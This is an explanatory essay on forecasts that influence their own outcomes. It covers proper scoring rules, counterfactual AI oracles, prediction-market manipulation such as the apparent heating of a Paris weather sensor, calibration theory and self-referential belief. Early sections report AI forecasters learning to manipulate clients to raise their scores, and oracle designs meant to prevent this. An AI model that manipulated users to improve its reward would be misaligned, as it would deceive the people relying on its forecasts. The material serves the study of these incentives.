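In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the client. Manipulation fell faster and further when two slightly different forecasts from the same network competed than when the reward for manipulation was simply removed. These results show that the method can work in training, though Hudson notes that it still needs testing in a more complex environment, preferably with real data.

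The proof assumes that all the experts have the same information. Suppose two experts know that A's chance is 0.5, but only the first knows that B's chance is 0.45, and the second reports 0.2 for B. If the first expert is honest, the client funds A and she earns nothing. If she reports 0.51 for B, he funds B, and she expects to gain about 0.06 because her report is still much closer to the truth than her rival's. Like the expert in the hiring market, she steers the client towards the option she knows more about. Hudson considers this less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model, and found no sign of dishonesty in the experiments where the two forecasts differed slightly.

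### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, an AI system that answers as if nobody will ever read its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* explains that a separate subsystem occasionally triggers an *erasure event*, which hides the answer from the users. The designers reward the oracle for accuracy only when this happens, so it can't raise its score by influencing anyone.

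Suppose the subsystem hides one answer in a hundred at random, and the oracle is scored only on those. Its expected score is then one hundredth of what a spectator would expect for the same forecast. Under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecast therefore maximizes the oracle's expected score again. This works like the forecast in a sealed envelope, except that people get to read most of the forecasts.

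For the epidemic, the oracle would forecast many cases, because many cases occur if the ministry doesn't read the forecast and does nothing. When the ministry does read the forecast, it orders distancing and the cases don't appear. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want warnings that they can make false by acting on them.

The oracle's answer shows that inaction would be dangerous, but not whether distancing would help or which kind would be best. Users must also leave some real warnings unread, which could be disastrous in an epidemic. Because only the hidden answers are scored, a hundred thousand answers would produce only about a thousand scores to learn from.

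Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits how much information an answer can contain, which leaves less room for manipulation. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* changes the counterfactual oracle so that erasure events happen only in the world model the system uses for planning. Users can then read every answer, but the quality of the answers depends on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads them.

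## Traders who act on the event they have bet on

Hiding a forecast keeps it from influencing the people who would have read it, but doesn't stop a forecaster from influencing the event herself. A prediction market may pay her well for doing so.

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a particular event happens. At 40 cents, a contract is a good buy for anyone who thinks the event has more than a 40% chance, so people often read the price as a probability. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, describe how the Iowa Electronic Markets create such contracts. A trader pays one dollar for a pair of contracts, one that pays if the event happens and one that pays if it doesn't, and can then sell either. So for every contract that pays if the event happens, someone holds one that pays if it doesn't.

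Suppose a trader buys 10,000 contracts at 40 cents each. Each contract pays $1 if a new factory opens by the end of the quarter, and the true chance of that is 40%. Her contracts cost $4,000 and are worth $4,000 on average. If she can raise the chance to 70%, they will be worth $7,000 on average, so she will act if acting costs her less than $3,000.

With 1,000 contracts she would gain only $300, but the cost of acting would not change. An exchange can therefore weaken the motive by limiting how many contracts each person holds, if it can tell when one person has several accounts. Someone who has bet against the factory has the same motive to delay it, and delay is often cheaper.

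### An honest forecast of a failure she caused

An expert paid by a strictly proper scoring rule still has a motive to influence the event. If she reports honestly, her expected score is G(q), the convex function introduced earlier, where q is the event's true probability. Under the Brier rule, a project manager whose project has a 60% chance of finishing on time has an expected score of −0.24. If she ensures that it finishes on time, or that it finishes late, her expected score rises to 0. At $10,000 a point, either choice raises her expected pay by $2,400, and it is usually easier to make a project late than to guarantee that it finishes on time.

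Other strictly proper rules have the same defect, because a strictly convex curve is never flat over any range and is highest at one of its ends, where the event is either certain to happen or certain not to.

The analysts who exaggerated a start-up's chances could affect the start-up only through their reports, so they had to misreport. The project manager can ruin her project and then honestly forecast that it will be late, so an audit of her forecasts would find nothing wrong with them.

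### Payments that never reward harm

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) worried that a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen might encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product launch might encourage sabotage. They looked for payment mechanisms that give nobody a reason to take actions that harm the client. They call these mechanisms *principal-aligned*, because economists call the client the principal. The client in their model only observes what happens and pays. He doesn't choose between policies, as *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) points out.

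Shi and colleagues characterise all the proper scoring rules that are principal-aligned. When the client wants an event to happen, a rule is aligned if g(p), the size of the expert's bet on the event, is never negative. Whatever she has forecast, her expected score then never falls as the event becomes more likely.

The Brier rule fails this test for every forecast below 0.5. Adding one point for success is just enough to fix it:

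| Forecast | Brier score, success | Brier score, failure | With bonus, success | With bonus, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.04 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | 0.96 | −0.64 |

An expert who has forecast a 0.2 chance of success does better under the plain Brier rule if the project fails, but the bonus makes her better off if it succeeds. The same bonus removed an adviser's reason to talk her client out of the better of two projects.

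The condition extends to quantities such as the number of days a task takes. In *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012), a worker tells a manager how long a task should take, the manager makes a forecast, and the worker then decides how fast to work. Suppose the company penalises the worker by the squared error of the forecast. If the forecast is ten days and she could finish in eight, she does best to wait until the tenth day to finish.

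Bacon and colleagues show that the worker's score must be proper and must never rise when she takes longer. For tasks of at most 20 days, one suitable score is 2xy − y² − 40x, where y is the forecast and x is the number of days the task takes. The expected score is still highest when y equals the expected number of days, so an honest forecast is best. With a forecast of ten days, finishing on the eighth day now earns −260, compared with −300 on the tenth. The sum of the worker's and manager's scores must also never rise with delay. Otherwise, the two could agree on a generous deadline, work slowly enough to meet it exactly, and both profit.

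### The cost of alignment

A flat fee is also principal-aligned, but it gives the expert no reason to gather information. To compare the costs of mechanisms fairly, Shi and colleagues measure how strongly each one rewards information. Their *Erratum* (2009) corrects the definition of this measure. Under the corrected definition, a rule provides incentive c if, for every fixed answer the expert could give without looking at the evidence, there is some true probability at which honesty would earn her at least c more than that answer.

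Under the Brier rule, the safest uninformed answer is 0.5, and she can earn at most 0.25 more than that by reporting honestly, so c is 0.25. She gains the same amount by making an even chance certain. So if the client halves her pay to reduce the temptation to interfere, he also halves her reward for information.

Alignment becomes expensive when there are many experts. In an ordinary market based on the Brier score, by contrast, each trader receives the new forecast's score minus the previous one's, so most of the payments cancel. If the market starts at 0.5, the client pays at most 0.25 points in total, however many people trade.

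Suppose one trader lowers the forecast from 0.9 to 0.2. She loses 0.63 points if the project succeeds and gains 0.77 if it fails. To remove her stake in failure, the client has to promise her a bonus of 1.4 points if the project succeeds. A bonus of 2 points would cover any possible revision, but if he promised that to each of 50 traders, he would owe 100 points if the project succeeded.

A cleverer design can't avoid this growth. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a principal-aligned mechanism costs the client more than an unaligned one by a factor roughly proportional to n, the number of agents. They find a similar result when the client's preferences are uncertain or the agents can take only certain actions.

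Oesterheld and Conitzer reach a related conclusion about experts who recommend an action to a client. Paying the experts in a way that keeps their recommendations honest amounts to giving or selling them shares in the client's project. Suppose each share pays one dollar if the project succeeds, and the client sells the first for one cent, the second for two cents, and so on. An expert who thinks the chance of success is 60% will buy shares until the price reaches 60 cents, which reveals her estimate. Because she can only buy, she can't profit from failure. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that a mechanism with several experts shouldn't let them sell short, which would allow them to profit if the project goes badly. An ordinary prediction market can't rule this out, because someone has to take the other side of every bet.

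### Traders who push in opposite directions

When people on both sides of a bet can affect the outcome, they waste some effort undoing each other's work. Ottaviani and Sørensen model employees who trade on whether their company will finish a project on time. The employees start with different opinions, dislike risk, and can each change the odds of success, but only with effort. Those who bet on success help the project, while those who bet on failure hinder it.

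The efforts usually don't cancel completely. Suppose two equally risk-averse traders put the project's chance of success at 40% and 10%. The price settles at about 21%, and they hold equal and opposite bets. An effort that multiplies the odds by 1.5 would raise the optimist's estimate from 40% to 50%. An equal effort that divides the odds by 1.5 would lower the pessimist's estimate only from 10% to about 7%. The optimist therefore has more reason to make the effort, and the project becomes somewhat more likely to succeed.

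Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that two traders who act on the event they have bet on push the price towards 50% on balance, whether it would otherwise be above or below, but never past it. A lone expert paid by the Brier rule pushes away from 50%.

The price in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model is still a sensible probability, but it includes the effects of all the traders' interference with the event. An executive who sees a price of 25% therefore doesn't learn what the chance would have been without a market. Reading the price as a probability also depends on a convenient assumption about how traders' attitudes to risk vary with their wealth, and Ottaviani and Sørensen expect the price to be biased in the more general case. They left it to others to measure how large these effects are in real markets.

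They also distinguish outcome manipulation from *price manipulation*, in which a trader moves the price to influence people who base decisions on it. Unlike delaying a factory to change the outcome, price manipulation works only if other people read the price.

### Five words on an earnings call

On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a quarterly earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". People had been betting on which words would come up during the call. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) put the market at $84,000 across the prediction platforms Kalshi and Polymarket. According to DL News, Armstrong told listeners that following the odds had distracted him.

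Nobody disputes that he said the words or that he knew about the bets, but that doesn't establish that he or anyone at Coinbase made money from them. Fortune (2025) treated the episode as a joke that raised a question about market manipulation. Seven weeks later, Coinbase announced that it would offer Kalshi-based prediction markets to its own customers (Roberts, 2025).

Traders who had bet against these words could do nothing to stop him, unlike the employees in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model. Changing the outcome also took him only a few seconds. If a contract on one of the words had been trading at 10 cents, an accomplice could have bought 1,000 for $100 and collected $1,000. The main limit on such a scheme is how many contracts other people will sell.

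### A warm evening at one weather station

Armstrong changed the event itself by saying the words. Someone can also change the record that the exchange uses to settle bets, without affecting the event. French authorities are investigating whether this happened with Polymarket's contracts on the daily maximum temperature in Paris, which in early April 2026 depended on a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport.

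Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports that on 6 April the station's reading rose by about 4°C in 12 minutes, to 22.5°C, before returning to normal. On 15 April it rose from 18°C to 22°C for a few minutes. No neighbouring station recorded a similar change. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, CNN, 2026) puts the winnings at $14,000 for 6 April and $20,000 for 15 April. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the second payout as $21,398.

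Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) also reports that betting volume on each contract was more than double what was typical for Paris temperatures that month. One trader bought contracts shortly before the second spike and made a 180-fold return, according to an analysis by the blockchain firm Bubblemaps cited in Ta Nea. Contracts that cost about half a cent each would produce that return.

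The French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police, alleging that someone had tampered with an automated data system. Two meteorologists said the readings were hard to explain by natural causes, and one thought that somebody had probably put a heating device near the sensor. NPR (2026) reported that a trader had deleted the account involved, and that people on online forums suspected a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. Kennedy and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed the cause.

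Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, on 19 April. It made no public announcement and didn't reverse the payouts, according to Ta Nea. Under French law, the alleged offence carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000. In July, the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*).

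These traders were betting on a thermometer reading, not on the weather itself, which was the standard example of an event that a forecaster can't influence. If somebody did heat the sensor, that raised the reading without making Paris any warmer. Moving the contract to Le Bourget still leaves it dependent on one instrument. If Polymarket used the median reading from five stations instead, a cheat would have to heat at least three. A more reliable measurement would not have helped with the Coinbase market, where the record of the call was accurate.

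### Betting on a result one already knows

Trading on inside knowledge changes neither the event nor the record. Kennedy and colleagues describe an earlier CNN investigation, which found evidence that one trader made nearly a million dollars in two years by correctly predicting American and Israeli military action against Iran. This raised suspicions of insider trading. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a suspected case at an accounting firm. *Ballon d'Or organizer files complaint over Polymarket bets* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports that the organiser of football's best-known individual award filed a complaint after 12 accounts won about $200,000 by betting on the exact top five for 2026.

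If these suspicions are correct, the insiders took money from people who knew less, and may have broken the law or their employers' rules. But their bets would have moved prices towards the truth. An insider is useful to somebody who only wants an accurate forecast, as long as she can't affect the result.

Traders with inside knowledge of an event can often influence it too. An official who knows the date of a military strike may also be able to change it. In a company, the people who know most about whether a project will be late are usually the people working on it. If the company bars them from its prediction market, they can no longer profit there by delaying the project, but the market also loses their information.

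## A machine that does the opposite of what is forecast

A trader who bets on an event and then brings it about makes her own forecast more accurate. A machine that makes every forecast wrong is just as easy to build. Suppose a box with a lamp on top reads a forecast each morning of the probability that the lamp will light that day. If the probability is below one half, the box lights the lamp. Otherwise, the lamp stays dark.

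Every probability we could forecast for the lamp is wrong, and even the best one, 0.5, misses by 0.5. Retraining on an event like this alternated for ever between forecasts of 1 and 0, and the health ministry in the epidemic example behaved in much the same way. A conditional forecast is correct here too ("the lamp will light if the box reads a number below 0.5"), but it doesn't tell us whether the lamp will light until somebody has chosen the number.

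A forecaster with a fixed rule also fails if we judge her over many days. The lamp lit on every day she forecast 0.3 and on no day she forecast 0.8. For any number she forecasts, the share of those days on which the lamp lit is either 0 or 1, so it differs from her forecast by at least 0.5.

### A chooser who works out the forecast for himself

Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that keeping a forecast secret doesn't always help the forecaster. He imagined a forecaster who has to infer from some body of information which of several options a man will choose. The man wants above all to do something other than what she predicts. He knows what information she has and has time to work out everything it implies before he chooses.

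Suppose the information implies that he will choose option A. He works this out and chooses B, so the information led to a false conclusion. It must therefore either contain a mistake or imply no prediction. Scriven considered this more serious than the familiar problem with published forecasts, which can be avoided by keeping the prediction secret. Here the predictor cannot make a correct prediction even in private. Scriven noted that a programmer could easily make a computer behave the same way.

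Scriven thought the man could defeat statistical predictions as well. If she predicts that he will choose from the first half of the options r% of the time, he can do so (100 − r)% of the time. This fails when r is 50, because the prediction then comes true. The lamp box avoids the problem by jumping from one extreme to the other at 0.5. Scriven used a similar jump to argue that Simon's proof about election forecasts doesn't cover every electorate.

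The philosophers Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found that the argument tacitly assumes the predictor can finish her calculation and the man can finish copying it. If she can't finish, her failure shows only that she needed a better computer, and if he can't, he won't know what to avoid. But the amount of calculation each of them needs depends on how much the other can do.

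For example, suppose that to finish calculating, the predictor and the chooser each need at least one step more than the other can take. If the chooser can take a million steps, a predictor who can take 1,000,001 will finish. He can't copy her calculation in time, so her prediction may well be right. A chooser with 1,000,002 steps would defeat her, but a predictor with 1,000,003 could predict him. Either side can always be beaten by an opponent with more steps, but no pair can both finish. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that a pair who could both finish is possible. They also rejected a chooser with unlimited steps, because neither he nor an equally unlimited predictor would ever stop calculating.

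This is a good reply to Scriven's argument about secret predictions, but it doesn't affect the lamp box, because the box reads the forecast and only has to compare it with 0.5.

### Determinism without a predictor

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) therefore focuses on the version in which the predictor must reveal her prediction. More speed or computing power can't help her, because the device always acts after she reveals it.

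This is puzzling if the universe is deterministic. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that an intelligence which knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle could calculate the whole future. It should therefore be able to work out whether the lamp will light. Yet the lamp box can run on a simple deterministic program, and it does the opposite of any forecast it reads.

Ismael answers that determinism doesn't imply that anything inside the universe could have Laplace's knowledge. In Newton's physics, no list of past events settles what happens next, because something missing from the list might still interfere, so the predictor would also need to know that her list was complete. Relativity makes the problem clearer, because something that happens on the Sun now can affect the Earth in about eight minutes, and nobody on Earth can find out about it sooner. The information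 that would settle a future event therefore never reaches the predictor early enough to use.

Limited information can't fully explain why a predictor fails to forecast a lamp that does the opposite of what she says. Distant events hardly affect a lamp on a table, and a bystander who overhears her forecast can predict what it will do. Ismael points out that the predictor's forecast, unlike the bystander's, is one of the causes of what the lamp does. To calculate whether it will light, she has to know which forecast she will give, and that is what she is trying to work out. Determinism makes prediction straightforward for someone outside the universe who knows its total state, but a predictor inside it has less information, and her predictions disturb what she predicts.

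Ismael also describes a version without a separate device, in which someone asks a machine whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If it displays "yes", it is wrong because its answer was not "no". If it displays "no", it is also wrong, because its answer was "no".

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) develops a general theory of limits on inference. In its simplest setting, people can set up a machine in various ways, and it then displays "yes" or "no". The machine can infer a fact about the universe if, for each yes-or-no question about that fact, at least one set-up guarantees the right answer. If the fact is the machine's own display, one such question is whether it will show "no". To answer correctly, the machine would have to display "yes" exactly when it displays "no". No set-up can make it do this, so every such machine has at least one fact it can't infer.

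The argument doesn't depend on the laws of physics or on how powerful the machine is. Wolpert also proves that no universe can contain more than one *strong inference device*, his counterpart to a computer that can run any program. Roughly, if each of two machines could answer any question about the other, we could set the first to display whatever the second displays and the second to display the opposite of what the first displays, but they couldn't both succeed.

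A machine can still predict a great deal, since these limits rest on questions about its own output or a rival's. They also apply to a machine that has to answer each question correctly, which is a stricter test than probabilistic forecasters usually face.

### Calibration over many days

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid studied whether a forecaster is *calibrated*, meaning that her probabilities match how often the events happen. If she gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 30% of them. A forecaster can be calibrated without skill. In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, so a forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have been calibrated.

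Dawid proved that if a forecaster derives all her forecasts from one consistent probability distribution, that distribution must give probability 1 to her being calibrated in the long run. *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats this as a sanity check. If she turns out not to be calibrated, an event to which she gave probability 1 has failed to happen, and this discredits all her forecasts.

David Oakes replied in 1985 with *Self-calibrating priors do not exist*. As *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) summarises his result, any deterministic forecasting rule will be miscalibrated in some possible world. *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?* (2024) describes such a world, where the true probability is f(α), which differs from α, whenever the rule forecasts α. On the days with that forecast, the event's frequency then tends towards f(α) rather than α.

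The lamp box is an extreme example, but a world can do the opposite of what is forecast without anything in it reading the forecasts. If the forecasting rule is fixed, each forecast depends only on past events, so the next event can depend on them in a way that contradicts the forecast. Dawid's forecaster can be certain that she is calibrated only because she gives such worlds a probability of zero, so if she lives in one, she will be wrong about her calibration forever.

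### Drawing the forecast at random

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed how the forecaster can guarantee calibration. She draws each forecast at random, and the box has to select on or off for the lamp before it reads the number she drew. The guarantee holds even if the box's designer knows her whole procedure, all her past forecasts and the probabilities she will use today. For example, she might announce 30% with probability one half and 60% otherwise (Foster and Hart, 2018, *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*).

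The two numbers can be much closer together. Suppose she uses only values on a fine grid from 0 to 1, where 0.49 and 0.51 are neighbours. For each value she keeps a running error: the number of times the lamp lit after that forecast minus the number of times the forecast implied. A positive error means the forecast has been too low. If some value has an error of exactly zero, she can use that one. Otherwise, since a forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low, there must be two neighbouring values of which the lower has been too low and the higher too high.

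Suppose the error is +6 for 0.49 and −3 for 0.51. She then draws 0.49 with probability 1/3 and 0.51 with probability 2/3, so the value with the larger error is less likely. The squares of the two errors add up to 45, and this is how today's result would change that sum:

| What the lamp does | If she drew 0.49 | If she drew 0.51 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | +6.38 | −2.70 | +0.33 |
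| Stays dark | −5.64 | +3.32 | +0.33 |

If the box could read the number first, it would light the lamp after 0.49 and leave it dark after 0.51, and the sum would always rise. Without the number, it can't make the sum rise by more than about 0.33 a day on average. At that rate, the sum would be about 3,300 after 10,000 days, and neither error could be larger than about 58, which is small compared with 10,000. In fact the sum grows faster when the errors are larger, so a little miscalibration can remain, but she can make it as small as she likes by using a finer grid.

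Ideally, she would choose a forecast equal to the share of past days on which the lamp lit after that same forecast. *Calibeating* (2022) points out that such a forecast would be a fixed point, which may not exist, and that choosing randomly between nearby forecasts works on average as a substitute. Reflective oracles, which a later section explains, also answer at random where a definite answer would be contradictory. According to *Experts Don't Cheat*, Alvaro Sandroni and colleagues extended the guarantee in 2003 to every subset of days that a computer program could pick out.

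But the method works only if the forecaster keeps the number she drew secret until the box has acted. This makes it useless for a weather service or a health ministry, whose forecasts are supposed to reach people in time for them to act.

### Treating 0.49 and 0.51 as nearly the same

Foster and Hart changed the calibration test and found a guarantee that holds even when the forecasts are published. Ordinary calibration puts forecasts of 29.99% and 30.01% in separate groups. Suppose it rains on 80 of the 100 days with the lower forecast and on 10 of the 200 days with the higher one. By the ordinary test, the forecaster is badly miscalibrated, even though all her forecasts were very close to 30% and it rained on 90 of the 300 days, which is exactly 30%.

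*Smooth calibration* groups nearby forecasts together. For each forecast, the judge averages the outcomes and the forecasts from all the days, then compares the two averages. Days whose forecasts are further from the one being judged get less weight in both averages, and the weight has to fall gradually with distance.

Suppose the forecaster alternates daily between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51. The lamp lights after every 0.49 and stays dark after every 0.51, so the ordinary calibration error is 0.51. Now suppose the error for each forecast is calculated using days with similar forecasts too, with a weight that falls linearly from 1 for an identical forecast to 0 for one 0.1 away. For a forecast of 0.49, the days with 0.51 get a weight of 0.8. The weighted share of days on which the lamp lit is then 1/1.8, or 0.556, and the weighted average forecast is 0.499, so the error is 0.057. By symmetry,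 the error is the same at 0.51. If she alternates between 0.499 and 0.501, the error falls to 0.005.

The judge could catch her again by ignoring any forecast more than 0.001 away from the one he is checking. So before she chooses her forecasts, he must set a limit on how quickly the weights may change. Foster and Hart prove that, for any such limit and any error level above zero, some deterministic procedure eventually keeps the smooth calibration error below that level. The procedure works against every device, including one that reads the forecasts, and it needs records of only a fixed number of recent days.

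| What the box has to go on | Ordinary calibration | Smooth calibration |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast, or a fixed rule from which to compute it | Impossible to guarantee | Possible |
| Only the probabilities of each forecast | Possible | Possible |

If the outcome is a fixed, continuous function f of the forecast, as in Simon's elections, most forecasts from a smoothly calibrated procedure must be close to fixed points, where f(p) = p. Whenever the forecast is near p, the outcome is near f(p), so the average forecast and average outcome match only if f(p) is close to p. The pollster could therefore find a nearly correct forecast without knowing how voters respond, given enough elections in which they respond the same way.

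However, smooth calibration is a weak guarantee when people act on a threshold. If the health ministry receives forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 on alternate occasions and orders distancing only after 0.51, many cases follow each forecast of 0.49, which is half of the occasions. The smoothed record looks almost perfect, even though anyone who knew the ministry's rule could have predicted exactly when the outbreaks would come.

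### Calibrated forecasts when nobody knows the response

Most people who react to forecasts aren't trying to make them wrong. Juan Carlos Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* handles their unknown reactions with procedures that can cope with a hostile opponent.

In Perdomo's model, a predictor sees some facts x about a person, such as age and smoking history, and gives a forecast p, such as the chance of heart disease. The outcome y can depend on x and p in any way, including with sudden jumps. The forecast can't change x or which people the predictor sees. He calls this setting *outcome performative*.

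He judges the predictor by a list of tests. Each test is a function c(x, p) with values between −1 and 1, and the predictor passes it if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero. A test that always equals 1 checks whether the forecasts are right on average, and one that equals 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else checks whether they are right on average among smokers.

To train the predictor, Perdomo starts with an *online* algorithm, which updates its forecasting rule after each outcome and keeps its test errors small even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. People who merely react to forecasts can't do worse than such an opponent. After n rounds, the company keeps all n rules and picks one at random for each new person. With probability 1 − δ, the error on every test is then at most

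R(n)/n + 4√((log m + log(1/δ))/n),

where m is the number of tests and R(n) is the limit on the online algorithm's total error. For a finite list of suitable tests, R(n) can be √(nm). With ten tests and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed error is about 0.12 after 10,000 rounds and 0.012 after a million. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and without further assumptions no method can improve on that rate, even when forecasts have no effect.

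One such online algorithm, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005, works roughly as follows. For each possible forecast p, it adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those made when the person and the forecast were similar. It then looks for a p at which the total is zero. If the total changes continuously with p and is positive at 0 and negative at 1, the intermediate value theorem guarantees that such a p exists. Otherwise the algorithm forecasts 0 or 1. The 1954 proof applied the same theorem to the voters' response. Here only the total that the algorithm computes has to be continuous, and its designers can ensure that.

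The tests therefore have to be continuous in the forecast as well. Perdomo's introduction refers to "all bounded functions", but his theorem for finite lists of tests and his example of a calibrated predictor with the worst accuracy both require continuity. The lamp box shows why. Suppose one test equals 1 when the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and a second test does the reverse. The lamp lights after every forecast below 0.5, so y − p is more than 0.5. It stays dark after every other forecast, so y − p is −0.5 or less. However the forecaster randomises, the sizes of the two average errors add up to at least 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more.

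Perdomo also shows that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a predictor that passes the right tests is nearly performatively stable compared with any chosen set of alternative predictors. Earlier proofs that training reaches a stable predictor generally required that small changes in a forecast produce only small changes in how people respond. His result covers abrupt responses too, such as school counsellors giving extra help to every pupil whose forecast falls below a cutoff.

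But a predictor can pass all these tests and still be as inaccurate as possible. In the extreme case, the event's probability becomes whatever the forecaster says it is. If she says 0.5, the event becomes a coin toss, and her expected squared error is 0.25. If she says 1, the event is certain and her error is zero. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so calibration gives her no reason to prefer the second.

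In Perdomo's own example, calibration leads to worse forecasts. For a forecast p, the true probability is p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A forecaster who corrects her errors therefore raises her low forecasts and lowers her high ones until she is switching between 0.5 and a number just above it. For continuous tests, her average errors are almost zero. But her expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example, while a forecast of 0 or 1 would have an error of only 0.01.

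Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer events as well as match them. But accuracy alone doesn't determine which way to steer, as the newspaper's forecast of a bank run showed. He notes that a company could instead train its predictor to favour particular outcomes, but somebody would then have to choose them.

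## Beliefs that change the chance of what is believed

Most of the forecasts discussed so far changed the world because someone or something reacted to them. A person's confidence can also affect how well she does, even if she tells nobody what she expects. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described several cases like this and asked what it would be rational to believe in each case. Konek and Levinstein discuss three of them in detail in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2017).

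In *Leap*, Bob is about to try to jump across a chasm. Confidence helps him so much that his chance of success equals his *credence*, or degree of belief, that he will succeed. If he is 70% confident, he has a 70% chance. In *Promotion*, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers to promote people who lack confidence, and Alice cannot hide what she thinks. If her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance is 1 − x.

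The response function is therefore f(x) = x for Bob and f(x) = 1 − x for Alice. Their expected squared errors, which are their Brier scores without the minus sign, are

- Leap: x(1−x)² + (1−x)x² = x(1−x)
- Promotion: (1−x)(1−x)² + x·x² = 1 − 3x + 3x².

| Credence | Chance in Leap | Expected error in Leap | Chance in Promotion | Expected error in Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
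| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Alice's case looks easy because the only fixed point, 0.5, also gives her the smallest expected error. Greaves thought 0.5 was presumably the only rational credence for her.

Bob's case is harder, because whatever he believes matches his chance of success. Greaves felt pulled in two directions, because no credence seems better than another if they all match the chances, yet only credences of 0 and 1 are sure to match what happens. If Bob cares only about accuracy, being certain that he will fall is as good as being certain that he will land safely.

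### Denying the child on the grass

Greaves's most troublesome case is *Imps*. Emily is walking in a garden, and a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2. If Emily is certain that the child is there, each of the ten is as likely to come out as to stay inside. If she makes herself certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out.

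Suppose she matches her credences about the ten to their actual chances. Her total expected squared error for all eleven children is then

(1−x)² + 10(x/2)(1−x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

Her total inaccuracy is 2.5 if she believes what she sees and only 1 if she denies it, because she is then completely wrong about one child but completely right about the other ten. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe. Under this measure, accepting it lowers her total inaccuracy whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse.

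The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty more harshly, but Emily would still get her best expected score by lowering her credence that there is a child on the grass, now to about 6% instead of 0.

These cases are a problem for *epistemic decision theory*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* also calls epistemic utility theory. It compares credences by their accuracy, using the methods decision theorists use to compare actions. Greaves tried several versions and found that one based on causal decision theory handled most of her cases well. But none seemed to give the intuitive answer in cases like Imps, where Emily should surely go on believing in the child she can see. Greaves concluded that our ordinary idea of rational belief doesn't fit a theory that judges beliefs by their consequences, even when accuracy is the only consequence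 that counts. She didn't conclude that Emily should take the bribe.

### A sentence about one's own credence

Bob and Alice affect events through their behaviour. Michael Caie argued in 2013 that a belief can also affect the truth of a sentence simply because the sentence is about that belief. Consider this one:

"Annie's credence in this sentence is not greater than 1/2."

*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) studies a sentence that an agent, Annie, makes true by giving it a credence of 0.5 or less and false by giving it a higher credence.

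The laws of probability require her credences in a sentence and in its negation to add up to 1. A well-known argument for obeying them is that if they don't, some other pair that does add up to 1 is closer to the truth, whether the sentence is true or false. Caie's objection is that Annie's choice of credences also settles whether the sentence is true. These are her squared errors for three choices:

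| Credence in the sentence | Credence in its negation | Error if true | Error if false | What her credence makes the sentence | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | True | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.125 | False | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | True | 0.5 |

The first pair breaks the laws of probability. The usual argument is that Annie should hold the second pair instead, because its error is smaller in both middle columns. But if she switches, the sentence becomes false and her error rises from 0.25 to 1.125. The smallest error she can have while obeying the laws is 0.5, twice her error with the first pair. So if rational credences are the ones that turn out most accurate, Annie ought to be incoherent. The usual argument relies on the same assumption as McCarthy's theory of scoring, that the truth is the same whichever forecast is made.

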